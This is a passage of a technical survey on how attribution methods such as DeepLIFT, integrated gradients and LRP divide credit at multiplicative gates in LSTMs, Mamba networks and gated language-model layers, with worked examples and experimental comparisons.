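The evidence from a trained LSTM comes from a movie-review classifier that Ancona and colleagues used in their 2018 conference paper comparing attribution methods. The classifier labels IMDB reviews as positive or negative. It turns each of the 5,000 most frequent words into a vector of 32 numbers, feeds the vectors to an LSTM with 64 units, and computes a single output. The team cut reviews off at 500 words and padded shorter ones. A 500-word review therefore involves 96,000 products (500 steps × 64 units × 3 products per unit).

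A second network, trained on the same reviews for comparison, replaces the LSTM with one ordinary layer of 250 neurons. This kind of network, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), doesn't multiply two varying signals together. Both networks classified 87.3 percent of the test reviews correctly, so accuracy doesn't explain any difference between their attributions.

The team judged attributions by a property that they call Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the attributions $R_i$ of those features sum to the change in the output when all of them are set to zero:

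$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = F(x) - F(x_{S=0}).$$

Sensitivity-$n$ is the same as summation-to-delta when $n$ is the total number of features and the reference is zero. For smaller $n$ it is stricter, and no method that gives one number per feature can satisfy it for every $n$ unless the model is linear. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ is 4 when $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, and removing either input or both reduces it to 0. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires a score of 4 for each input, but Sensitivity-2 requires the two scores to sum to 4.

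Because exact agreement is impossible, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came. For a given $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features, removed each set separately, and computed the Pearson correlation between the change in the output and the sum of the removed features' attributions. They averaged the correlation over about 1,000 samples and repeated this for different values of $n$. In the text networks, a word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its 32 numbers.

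On the MLP, all the methods that distinguish positive from negative evidence did equally well. The team's explanation is that this shallow network behaves almost linearly on the task, and these methods give identical attributions on a linear model. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT did clearly worse than integrated gradients. An early version of the paper reports the same outcome for another test, in which the team removed words one at a time in order of attribution, once starting with the most important and once with the least important.

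Because the MLP was an easy case, comparing it with the LSTM doesn't isolate the effect of the products. The score can also miss double counting. In the product above, the ordinary gradient assigns 4 to each input, which is exactly what Sensitivity-1 requires. A method can therefore predict the effect of removing one word at a time quite well and still get the total wrong.

Other researchers had adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to LSTMs by changing its rule for multiplication, with interesting results. Ancona and colleagues knew of this work but didn't include such a change because the modified rule no longer fits their formula and would have needed separate code.

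### Saturated gates and multiplied gates

This result seems to contradict the 2016 preprint, in which Shrikumar and colleagues described DeepLIFT as "capable of handling RNN memory units gated by activations that have vanishing gradients". Their argument was about saturation. If the weighted sum behind a gate goes from 0 to 6, the gate opens from 0.5 to 0.998, but the slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient barely reflects the change. The Rescale multiplier is 0.083, more than thirty times as large. Multiplied by the input change of 6, it gives the gate's full change of 0.498.

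The Rescale rule corrects for saturation in computing the gate's value, but it doesn't handle the multiplication that follows. Errors from saturation and multiplication can partly cancel. In the one-step example, the true change is 0.555. The plain gradient times the input gives $x$ a score of 0.409, which is too low because the gates and the candidate are partly saturated. DeepLIFT with ordinary gradients at the products gives 1.049, which is further from the true change even though it corrects for saturation. With plain gradients, the small slopes counteract the double counting at the products, and the Rescale rule removes that effect.

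The preprint's claim was defensible as a description of the method, since the preprint also gave a rule for products. But its experiments used only convolutional networks, on images and DNA, so they didn't test the claim on a memory unit. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2019) write in a later book chapter, *Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, that DeepLIFT was designed specifically for feed-forward networks and "therefore assumes no multiplicative interactions". That description fits the rules in the 2017 paper but not those in the preprint.

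Researchers also disagree about whether a gate should receive any credit. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, a 2019 study of relevance propagation, argues that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves, which would give all the credit to the gated signal. Researchers are still proposing new rules for assigning credit inside the cell. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) treats the LSTM cell as three layers and normalizes the shares of credit at each layer to add up to 1.

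## Rules for dividing a product between its factors

To get the total right for a product $ab$, a rule has to divide the interaction term $\Delta a\,\Delta b$ between the two factors instead of giving all of it to both. If $a$ gets a share $\lambda$ of this term and $b$ gets the rest, the contributions are

$$C_a = b^0\,\Delta a + \lambda\,\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad C_b = a^0\,\Delta b + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

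They add up to $\Delta(ab)$ whatever $\lambda$ is, so the choice of $\lambda$ needs some justification other than summation-to-delta.

### The symmetric product rule

In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues set $\lambda$ to one half. Their multipliers are

$$m_a = b^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta b, \qquad m_b = a^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a.$$

Each factor's multiplier is thus the average of the other factor's values in the two runs. The rule is complete because

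$$\Delta a\,\big(b^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta b\big) + \Delta b\,\big(a^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\big) = b^0\,\Delta a + a^0\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b = \Delta(ab).$$

For the rectangle whose sides grow from 2 to 5 and from 3 to 4, the contributions are $3 \times 3.5 = 10.5$ and $1 \times 3.5 = 3.5$, which add up to the correct 14. Unlike the Rescale rule, this rule involves no division, so it needs no special case for an unchanged factor.

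The symmetric rule also resolves the discrepancy with the SiLU, $x\,\sigma(x)$. When $x$ rises from 0 to 2, the rule assigns 1.38 to $x$ as a direct factor and 0.38 to $x$ through the sigmoid. The total is 1.76, the same as when a program treats the SiLU as a single function.

The preprint calls these multipliers "viable choices" and gives no argument for preferring them. The Shapley value provides one. A product has two factors, which can change in only two orders. If $a$ changes first, its effect is $b^0\Delta a$, and if it changes second, its effect is $b\,\Delta a$. The average is

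$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(b^0 + b\big)\,\Delta a = \big(b^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta b\big)\,\Delta a,$$

which is the symmetric rule. Lundberg and Lee proposed combining DeepLIFT with Shapley values in just this way, by computing the Shapley value for each small component of a network and passing the resulting multipliers backward. For a multiplication, their recipe gives the symmetric rule.

Integrated gradients gives the same answer. Along the straight line from the reference, the derivative with respect to $a$ is the current value of $b$, which is $b^0 + \alpha\,\Delta b$. Its average as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1 is again $b^0 + \Delta b/2$.

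The two methods agree only for functions like the product. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) studied how to divide a change in the value of a known formula, such as one for a firm's spending, among its variables. They compared the Shapley value with the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, identifies as the integrated gradients formula. The two methods agree for a function if and only if it is a multilinear function plus a sum of one-variable functions. A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no variable appears twice in the same product, so $ab$ is multilinear but $a^2b$ is not.

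Sun and Sundararajan also proved that only one method meets five conditions for all functions of this class. The conditions include that a variable with no effect gets no share, and that the shares stay the same when the variables are relabeled or their units or zero points change. For a bare product, this method is the symmetric rule. The relabeling condition excludes every other constant value of $\lambda$, so the result supports the symmetric rule only if a gate and the signal it multiplies should be treated alike.

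### Where the rule departs from integrated gradients

In the counterexample from Ancona and colleagues, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ with $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and references of zero, both factors rise from 0 to 2. The symmetric rule gives each factor a multiplier of 1 and a contribution of 2, which the Rescale rule passes back unchanged to $x_1$ and $x_2$. The contributions now sum to 4, which equals the change in $h$, but integrated gradients assigns $8/3$ to $x_1$ and $4/3$ to $x_2$.

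The difference arises in the ReLUs, before the multiplication. Integrated gradients moves the two *inputs* at a constant rate. In the plane of the two factors, its path therefore follows the second factor's axis from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 2/3)$, while the first ReLU is still off, and then goes straight to $(2, 2)$. The symmetric rule uses only the endpoints of the factors, and its result is the same as integrating along the direct line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$.

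For a product, moving from one path to another changes the contribution of $a$ by the area between the paths. Here that area is a triangle with a base of $2/3$ and a height of 2, so it measures $2/3$, the amount by which the contribution of $x_1$ under integrated gradients exceeds 2. The methods agree on a bare product because the two orders in the Shapley value follow the edges of a rectangle, one along each pair of sides, and the straight line cuts the rectangle in half. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) compares these three paths using Stokes' theorem, which relates integrals along paths to the region between them.

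The Shapley value of each input is 2, since neither input alone raises the output above zero. The symmetric rule gives the same values here because each factor depends on only one input, so switching on an input is the same as switching on its factor. The two methods can differ when one input feeds both factors, as a word does in an LSTM.

### A product written as squares

The symmetric rule can also be obtained from the 2017 rules alone. The papers discussed here don't make this argument, so we derive it here. Any product can be written with two squares:

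$$ab = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2\big].$$

This form contains only weighted sums and a one-input nonlinearity, so the Linear and Rescale rules cover all of it. The Rescale multiplier of a square is

$$\frac{u^2 - (u^0)^2}{u - u^0} = u + u^0.$$

Let $s = a + b$ and $d = a - b$. Chaining the multipliers back to $a$ gives

$$m_a = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(s + s^0) - (d + d^0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[2b + 2b^0\big] = b^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta b.$$

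Because $b$ enters $d$ with a weight of −1, the minus sign becomes a plus, and the multiplier for $b$ is $a^0 + \Delta a/2$. These are the same multipliers as in the preprint. Someone with only the 2017 paper could therefore have obtained the correct total for an LSTM by rewriting every multiplication in terms of two squares.

Positive numbers can also be multiplied by adding their logarithms, $ab = \exp(\log a + \log b)$. The Linear and Rescale rules cover this form too, and it is also complete, but it divides the change in proportion to the changes in the logarithms:

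$$C_a = \Delta(ab)\,\frac{\log(a/a^0)}{\log(a/a^0) + \log(b/b^0)}.$$

Suppose $a$ goes from 1 to 2 and $b$ from 1 to 4, so the product rises by 7. The symmetric rule assigns 2.5 to $a$ and 4.5 to $b$. The logarithmic form assigns a third of 7, or 2.33, to $a$ and 4.67 to $b$, because $a$ doubles once and $b$ doubles twice. The logarithmic form doesn't work for an LSTM, because the candidate and the memory can be zero or negative.

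The two results differ because the two versions have different numbers of nonlinear layers. The version with squares is a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, and DeepLIFT always agrees with integrated gradients on such networks. The version with logarithms has two nonlinear layers in a row, so the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this dependence on implementation, which affects even a single multiplication. Integrated gradients depends only on the function, so it gives 2.5 and 4.5 for both versions.

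### One-sided splits

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the whole interaction term to $a$:

$$C_a = b\,\Delta a, \qquad C_b = a^0\,\Delta b.$$

This rule is complete, and it uses the actual value of one factor and the reference value of the other. It changes $b$ first, with $a$ still at its reference value, and then changes $a$. In the rectangle, the contributions are 12 and 2. In the opposite order they are 9 and 5, and the symmetric rule averages the two orders.

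A one-sided rule thus gives the interaction term to the factor that changes last, as Kakati and Puhan point out. This may be reasonable if the order is meaningful. A forget gate acts on a memory that already exists, so one could let the memory change first and the gate second, which gives the interaction term to the gate. But one could also argue that the gate only determines how much the memory counts, and give the interaction term to the memory. Both versions satisfy summation-to-delta and approach the ordinary gradient as the input approaches the reference, so neither property can be used to choose between them.

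### Products of three factors

For the three-factor products in VMamba, Kakati and Puhan divide each interaction term equally among the factors in it, so the contribution of $a$ to $abc$ is

$$C_a = b^0c^0\,\Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}c^0\,\Delta a\,\Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2}b^0\,\Delta a\,\Delta c + \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta a\,\Delta b\,\Delta c.$$

The other two contributions follow by exchanging the letters. Integrated gradients gives the same halves and thirds, since they are the averages of $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ between 0 and 1. Kakati and Puhan prove that the rule is complete and equals the Shapley value for three players, but only for the product, not for the whole network. If one factor has not changed, the rule reduces to the symmetric rule for the other two, multiplied by the constant factor.

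In an example from Sun and Sundararajan, a firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by its partial derivative at the final values gives attributions of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86. The three-factor rule gives 8.58, 62.33 and 15.08, which add up to 86 before rounding.

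A program that has only the two-factor rule can handle three factors by computing $ab$ first and then multiplying by $c$. The total is correct, but the shares depend on the grouping. If all three factors rise from 0 to 2, the output rises to 8. The rule assigns 4 to $c$ and 4 to $ab$, then splits the 4 for $ab$ equally, so $a$ and $b$ get 2 each, even though the function is symmetric in all three factors. Averaging over the three possible groupings gives $8/3$ to each factor, and Kakati and Puhan prove that this average always equals the three-factor rule.

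### Treating the gate as a constant

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) used a different rule when they extended layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to LSTMs in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. In each product, they call the factor multiplied by the gate the source. If the product has relevance $R$, the source receives all of $R$ and the gate receives zero.

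They argue that the gate has already had its effect during the forward pass, when it set how much of the source to keep. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance from the layers above. The gate's value therefore still influences the explanation, even though the gate and the words that control it receive no relevance through this route.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* later gave this rule a mathematical justification. It models the relevance of a gated product as $\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$ times a constant, where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the weighted sums behind the gate and the signal. It then finds the nearest point where this expression is zero. A sigmoid is never zero, so $z_s$ must be zero there, and the nearest such point leaves $z_g$ unchanged. The gate's term in a first-order expansion around that point is therefore zero.

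The argument is exact if the signal passes through a ReLU or no nonlinearity. With tanh, saturation makes the signal's first-order term differ from the value to be explained. If both factors come from sigmoids, neither can reach zero, and the argument suggests a different rule.

The chapter lists three alternatives that researchers have used in LRP. The first gives the gate and the signal half the relevance each. The second divides the relevance in proportion to their values, and the third in proportion to their absolute values. The second rule can produce extreme shares when the values have opposite signs. For example, values of 0.9 and −0.8 receive 9 times and −8 times the relevance.

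Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, carried the gate-as-constant rule over to DeepLIFT. They treat each gate as a weight that applies at one time step. The signals become differences from the reference, while the gates keep their actual values. For a signal $s$ and a gate $q$, the contributions are

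$$C_s = q\,\Delta s, \qquad C_q = 0.$$

The product changes by $q\,\Delta s + s^0\,\Delta q$. The rule therefore matches the one-sided split in which the signal changes last, except that it omits the gate's term, $s^0\,\Delta q$. It is complete only if the signal's reference value is zero or the gate has not changed. LRP does not have this problem because it uses no reference and assigns all the relevance to the signal.

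Suppose the gate opens from 0.5 to 0.9 while the signal rises from 1 to 2. The product rises by 1.3, from 0.5 to 1.8, but the rule assigns only 0.9. If the signal stays at 1, the product still rises by 0.4 and the rule assigns nothing. Giving the signal the entire change, with a multiplier of $\Delta(qs)/\Delta s$, would restore the total, but that multiplier is undefined when the signal has not changed and can become very large when the signal has changed only slightly.

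Poerner and colleagues used a reference in which every word vector is zero. With this reference, the gate-as-constant rule would account for the whole change if the LSTM had no biases. Their LSTM does have biases, including one on the candidate, so its reference memory is generally not zero and the contributions can miss part of the change.

### The rules in an LSTM cell

In the one-step cell from the previous section, the input and output gates rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the candidate rises from 0 to 0.8, and the output rises from 0 to 0.555. Under the symmetric rule, the output gate has a multiplier of $0.617/2 \approx 0.309$, half the final value of $\tanh(c)$, so it contributes $0.4 \times 0.309 \approx 0.123$. The multiplier of $\tanh(c)$ is 0.7, the average of the output gate's initial and final values. Multiplying this by the Rescale multiplier of 0.857 gives $c$ a multiplier of 0.600.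 The input gate then contributes $0.600 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.096$, and the candidate contributes $0.600 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.336$.

| Rule | Output gate $o$ | Input gate $i$ | Candidate $g$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.555 | 1.049 |
| Symmetric | 0.123 | 0.096 | 0.336 | 0.555 |
| One-sided, interaction to the gate | 0.247 | 0.137 | 0.171 | 0.555 |
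| One-sided, interaction to the signal | 0 | 0 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Gate as constant | 0 | 0 | 0.555 | 0.555 |

The last two rows agree because both gated signals have reference values of zero. The candidate's share ranges from less than a third of the output to all of it, although four of the five rules are complete.

In this cell, $x$ receives 0.555 under every complete rule because it drives both gates and the candidate. The rules give different explanations only when different words drive the gate and the signal.

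That happens at the second step, where the first word has stored 0.72 in memory and the second word changes only the forget and output gates. In one version, the second word raises both gates from 0.5 to 0.9. In the other, it still raises the output gate but lowers the forget gate to 0.1. The table compares the rules with the Shapley values of the two words, which require running the cell with each word alone. Some rows are off by one in the last digit because of rounding.

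| Rule | First word, gate opens | Second word, gate opens | First word, gate shuts | Second word, gate shuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.741 | 0.456 | 0.093 | −0.230 |
| Symmetric | 0.311 | 0.203 | 0.151 | −0.086 |
| Gate as constant | 0.513 | 0 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.343 | 0.170 | 0.119 | −0.054 |

The correct totals are 0.513 when the forget gate opens and 0.065 when it shuts. In both cases, the symmetric rule comes fairly close to the Shapley value but doesn't equal it, because chaining the two products and the tanh between them introduces an error.

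### Whether a gate deserves credit

The second word in this example has no content of its own because its candidate is zero. Without it, however, the forget and output gates would stay at 0.5 and the output would be 0.173 instead of 0.513. About two thirds of the output depends on the second word, but the gate-as-constant rule gives it a score of zero. If the word instead shuts the forget gate, it removes most of what the first word stored and still scores zero. The scores are therefore misleading about which words the output depends on.

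The case against the gate-as-constant rule is strongest for words that modify others, such as "not" or "used to be", because the rule cannot credit them for any effect they have through the gates. But these words also affect later candidates through the hidden state, and the rule can credit them for that. On movie reviews, Arras and colleagues observed that "not" received a negative score for the class "very negative" when a word like "horrible" followed, and a positive score when a word like "funny" followed. The rule can therefore capture some of the effect of negation, but only the part that reaches the output through the signals.

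The case against crediting gates is that a gate carries no evidence of its own. It is always positive, so whether the product speaks for or against a class depends on the signal. Over long sequences, crediting gates can also bury the word that supplied the evidence. Suppose the first word stores a value and ten neutral words follow, each of which opens the forget gate from 0.5 to 0.9 and adds nothing. Under the symmetric rule, each step multiplies the first word's contribution by 0.7, the average of the two gate values, while the memory itself shrinks only by a factor of 0.9. After ten steps the first word's share of the memory is

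$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^{10} \approx 0.08.$$

The neutral words get the other 92 percent of the credit because they kept the gate open. A reader who wants to know where the sentiment in a review comes from would prefer the gate-as-constant rule, which gives all the credit to the first word.

Much of this disagreement depends on the reference. A zero input leaves the forget gate half open, so neutral words that open it further get credit for preserving the memory. If a forget-gate bias of 1 raises the gate's reference value to 0.73, the first word gets about 37 percent of the credit for the memory. If the reference is a sequence of neutral words that hold the gate at 0.9, the gate stays at its reference value and even the symmetric rule gives the first word all the credit. A word that shuts the gate would still get a negative score. However, such a reference may make the reference memory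 nonzero, and then the gate-as-constant rule no longer satisfies summation-to-delta. Because DeepLIFT explains a difference between two runs, the symmetric rule with a carefully chosen reference is easier to defend than a rule that ignores the change in one factor.

A program can also report the credit for gates and the credit for content separately. Kakati and Puhan do this for VMamba by distinguishing the contributions that pass through the input-dependent parameters from those that pass through the content. MambaLRP instead treats those parameters as constants. Separate totals show how much of an explanation depends on crediting the gates.

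*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* proposes changing the network instead. In one of its designs, the forget gate is always 1, and the input and output gates receive signals only from other memory cells, not directly from the input. A word then enters the memory only through the candidate, and the forget gate gets no credit because it is constant. The chapter argues that such simplified LSTMs can solve many of the same problems about as well. Changing the design doesn't help explain a standard LSTM that is already trained, however.

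### Contextual decomposition

All the rules so far give each factor a single number, so they must either divide the interaction term or drop part of the change. Murdoch and colleagues avoid this choice by scoring phrases. Their method, contextual decomposition, starts with a phrase that the user selects and splits the memory and the hidden state at every step into two parts:

$$c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t.$$

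The $\beta$ parts come from the phrase alone. The $\gamma$ parts contain everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. The method uses no reference input and divides the output's value rather than a difference.

The method first writes each gate and candidate as a sum of shares from the current word, the phrase's part of the previous hidden state, the remaining part of that state and the bias. For two terms inside a tanh, the share of the first is

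$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

This average over the two orders has the same form as RevealCancel, except that it groups terms by source instead of by sign. With up to four terms, the method averages over all orders, though Murdoch and colleagues got better results when the bias always came first.

Once the gates are written as sums, the products in the cell update become products of sums, and the method multiplies them out. A term goes to $\beta$ if both factors come from the phrase, or if one does and the other is a bias. A term that combines the phrase with another word goes to $\gamma$, as does the product of two biases.

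In the two-word example, the memory before the second step is 0.72, all from the first word. The open forget gate's value is 0.9, of which a constant 0.5 is attributed to the bias and 0.4 to the second word. If the phrase is the first word, its part of the new memory is $0.5 \times 0.72 = 0.36$, and the remaining $0.4 \times 0.72 = 0.288$ goes to $\gamma$. DeepLIFT's expansion of the product has the same two terms, where 0.36 is the effect of the memory alone and 0.288 is the interaction term. The phrase's part is 0 if it is the second word and the full 0.648 if it contains both words.

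Subtracting the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase then gives the interaction between them. Murdoch and colleagues measure negation this way in phrases such as "not bad". In the example, the interaction between the two words accounts for 0.288 of the memory.

Contextual decomposition makes an exception for the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting it in the same way did not improve the results, so the method treats the whole gate as a constant that multiplies both parts of the memory. The first word's score for the output is 0.286, the second word's is still 0 and the pair's is 0.513, which leaves an interaction of 0.227.

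For any one phrase, the two parts add up to the output exactly. But each word's score excludes its interactions with other words, so the scores of separate words do not satisfy summation-to-delta. The method also takes more computation than DeepLIFT's single backward pass, because it has to run again for each word or phrase scored.

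## How the repaired rules perform in experiments

All complete product rules give the same total, so experiments test how a rule divides it. They check whether the network relies on the features with the highest scores. The early tests used recurrent networks that processed text, and most used rules that gave the gates no credit. A more recent test applies the symmetric product rule to an image network whose products resemble those of an LSTM.

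### Finding the word behind a prediction

Poerner and colleagues designed two tests in which they knew roughly where the most relevant word should be. In the first, they shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents and had a network classify each one. If the network classifies a document as "electronics", the word with the highest score for that class should come from a post about electronics. The sentences came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts on 20 topics, and from positive and negative Yelp reviews.

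In the second test, a network reads an English sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. The subject can be many words back, so the network has to remember whether it was singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the highest score should go to the subject, "link", even though "editor" is closer to the verb.

The team trained LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler gated design) and two kinds of quasi-recurrent network, which compute their gates by convolution. They ran DeepLIFT with the gate-as-constant rule. For the LSTMs, the table gives the fraction of cases in which each method's top word was correct. LIMSSE, the team's own method, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on random substrings of up to six words.

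| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, gate as constant | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| LRP, gate as constant | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gradient × input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

On the other three gated networks, DeepLIFT found the subject in 90 or 91 percent of cases. Always choosing the last word before the verb would have been right in about two thirds of cases. LIMSSE did best on the newsgroups but did poorly on grammar, where a six-word substring often can't contain both the subject and the words that separate it from the verb.

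These results show that DeepLIFT can work well on an LSTM when it doesn't use the ordinary gradient at the gates. They don't show that a constant gate is better than a symmetric split, because Poerner and colleagues tried only one gate rule. They chose it because Ancona and colleagues had obtained poor results when the gates took part in the backward pass. The tests also consider only the top word, so they don't check the total or the negative scores. The expected answer is usually a content word, such as a noun or a topic word. The grammar test, for example, counts "few" as a miss, though Poerner and colleagues point out that it is a reasonable clue that a plural verb will follow.

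### Four gate rules on arithmetic and sentiment

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) directly compared several gate rules in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, but for LRP rather than DeepLIFT. They left DeepLIFT out because its creators had described extending it to recurrent networks as an open question.

In the first task, the network reads a sequence of numbers, each of which arrives through one of two input channels. Exactly two numbers use the first channel, and the network has to output their sum or, in a second version, their difference. An LSTM with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters can do this almost perfectly. A good attribution should give those two numbers scores proportional to their values, with the sign reversed for the one the network subtracts, and give the other numbers zero.

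The team trained 50 LSTMs for each version and tested each on 2,500 sequences. The table shows the results for subtraction, averaged over the networks. The last column is the share of all relevance, ignoring signs, that went to the two numbers that matter.

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ideal result* | 1 | −1 | 100% |
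| LRP, gate as constant | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP, split in proportion to values | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |
| LRP, split in proportion to absolute values | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |
| Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |

On addition, contextual decomposition was also nearly perfect, but the three LRP rules that give relevance to the gate still failed. Subtraction is harder because the network has to store which number came first.

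The second task was to classify movie reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words from each sentence and measured the change in accuracy. They scaled the results so that deleting random words scores 0 and occlusion scores 100. Occlusion blanks out each word in turn and records the change in the predicted probability, which is similar to the test itself. When the team deleted the most relevant words from correctly classified sentences, the gate-as-constant rule scored 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient × input 66, the proportional split 15 and the equal split −3.

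This is strong evidence for the gate-as-constant rule within LRP, but it only partly applies to DeepLIFT. LRP's equal split gives the gate half of the product's relevance regardless of the gate's value on other inputs. The symmetric rule does the same only if both reference values are zero. If a gate is 0.9 in both the reference and actual runs, the symmetric rule gives it no contribution. The experiments therefore count against splitting the whole output equally, which is different from splitting only the interaction term equally.

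The success of gradient × input on the arithmetic task also suggests that these networks were an easy case for rules that ignore the gates. The method's scores added up to almost exactly the output, with little sign of double counting. That would happen if the gates were saturated, because their gradients would be close to zero and a rule that ignored them would lose little. The team suspects that saturated gates also caused contextual decomposition to fail on subtraction.

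The usual version of the task includes markers that indicate which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues removed them because nobody knows how much relevance a marker should receive. An LSTM can use its gates to store only the marked numbers, so the test without markers leaves out the case in which the rules disagree most.

### When the cause acts through a gate

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that the gate-as-constant rule did worse on the arithmetic task when the LSTM had more memory cells. The paper suggests that larger networks also use their gates to store the numbers.

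The same chapter describes a game in which the gate-as-constant rule misses an important event. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, but the coins count only after it has picked up a money bag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward from the sequence of moves. It stored whether the agent had the bag and used this to open the input gate of a cell that counted coins. The gate-as-constant rule gave relevance to the coins but none to the bag, while the equal split and the proportional split both gave relevance to the bag. The chapter shows this only on example sequences, without an overall score, but the cause is clear, because the bag affects the prediction through the gate and the rule passes no relevance through gates.

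The gate-as-constant rule also performed worse when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared rules for the gate in each Mamba block while developing MambaLRP, their version of LRP. They used a flipping test, which removes the input piece by piece and records the score of the predicted class, once starting with the least relevant pieces and once with the most relevant. The result is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second, so a higher number means a better ranking.

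| Rule for the gate | Movie reviews | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| Ordinary gradient | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Gate as constant | 1.58 | 3.59 |

The ordinary gradient double-counts the product, but it still beat one of the two rules that conserve the total. The equal split gives each factor exactly half its ordinary gradient, so the factors' relative contributions within the product stay the same. The halving still changes their contributions relative to connections that bypass the gate, which are not halved.

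MambaLRP holds the gate-like factors constant in the products inside Mamba's recurrence. Using the ordinary gradient there instead lowered the scores to 0.58 on the reviews and 0.14 on the photographs. The team did not report testing a split between the factors at these products.

### Gated layers and attention in language models

Many current language models have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two signals computed from the same input. Their attention layers also multiply each word's content by a weight that depends on the input. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) applied LRP's product rules to such models to estimate the effects of internal components.

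Activation patching measures such an effect directly. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and record the change in the output. Because this takes a separate run for every component, a common shortcut is to multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient. RelP replaces the gradient with LRP coefficients. It holds attention weights and normalization factors constant and uses the equal split for gated layers.

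On 100 pairs of prompts in which two people's names are swapped, RelP generally agreed with activation patching more closely than the gradient did across eight models. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 with the gradient to 0.956 with RelP. GPT-2 has no gated feed-forward layers, so this improvement comes from the other rules. RelP also did better on Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which do have such layers, but the comparison changes all the rules at once, so it doesn't show how much the equal split contributed. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, where the researchers call for a more careful choice of rules.

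The equal split also has a drawback when it is used to explain a difference between two prompts. If only one factor of a product $ab$ changes, the product changes by $b\,\Delta a$, but the equal split assigns only half of that change. DeepLIFT's symmetric rule uses the values from both runs and assigns all of it. Researchers still use the equal split for this purpose. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to gated layers in a study of how consistent the circuits found in language models are.

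### DeepLIFT rules in a selective recurrence

MambaLIFT, the adaptation of DeepLIFT by Kakati and Puhan, tests the symmetric rule and its three-factor version in VMamba. This network divides an image into patches and reads them in four different orders. For each order it keeps a state $h_t$, which it updates at every patch:

$$\bar{A}_t = e^{\tau_t A}, \qquad h_t = \tau_t B_t u_t + \bar{A}_t\, h_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = D u_t + C_t h_t.$$

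Here $u_t$ is the content of the current patch, $y_t$ is the output, and $A$ and $D$ are fixed weights. The network computes $\tau_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the content, so it can select what to store and what to read out. $\bar{A}_t$ acts like an LSTM's forget gate, $\tau_t B_t$ like its input gate and $C_t$ like its output gate, but $B_t$ and $C_t$ can be negative, unlike an LSTM's gates.

MambaLIFT uses the symmetric rule for $\bar{A}_t h_{t-1}$ and $C_t h_t$, and the three-factor rule for $\tau_t B_t u_t$. MambaLRP, the main method in the comparison, gives no credit to the selection parameters $\tau_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$.

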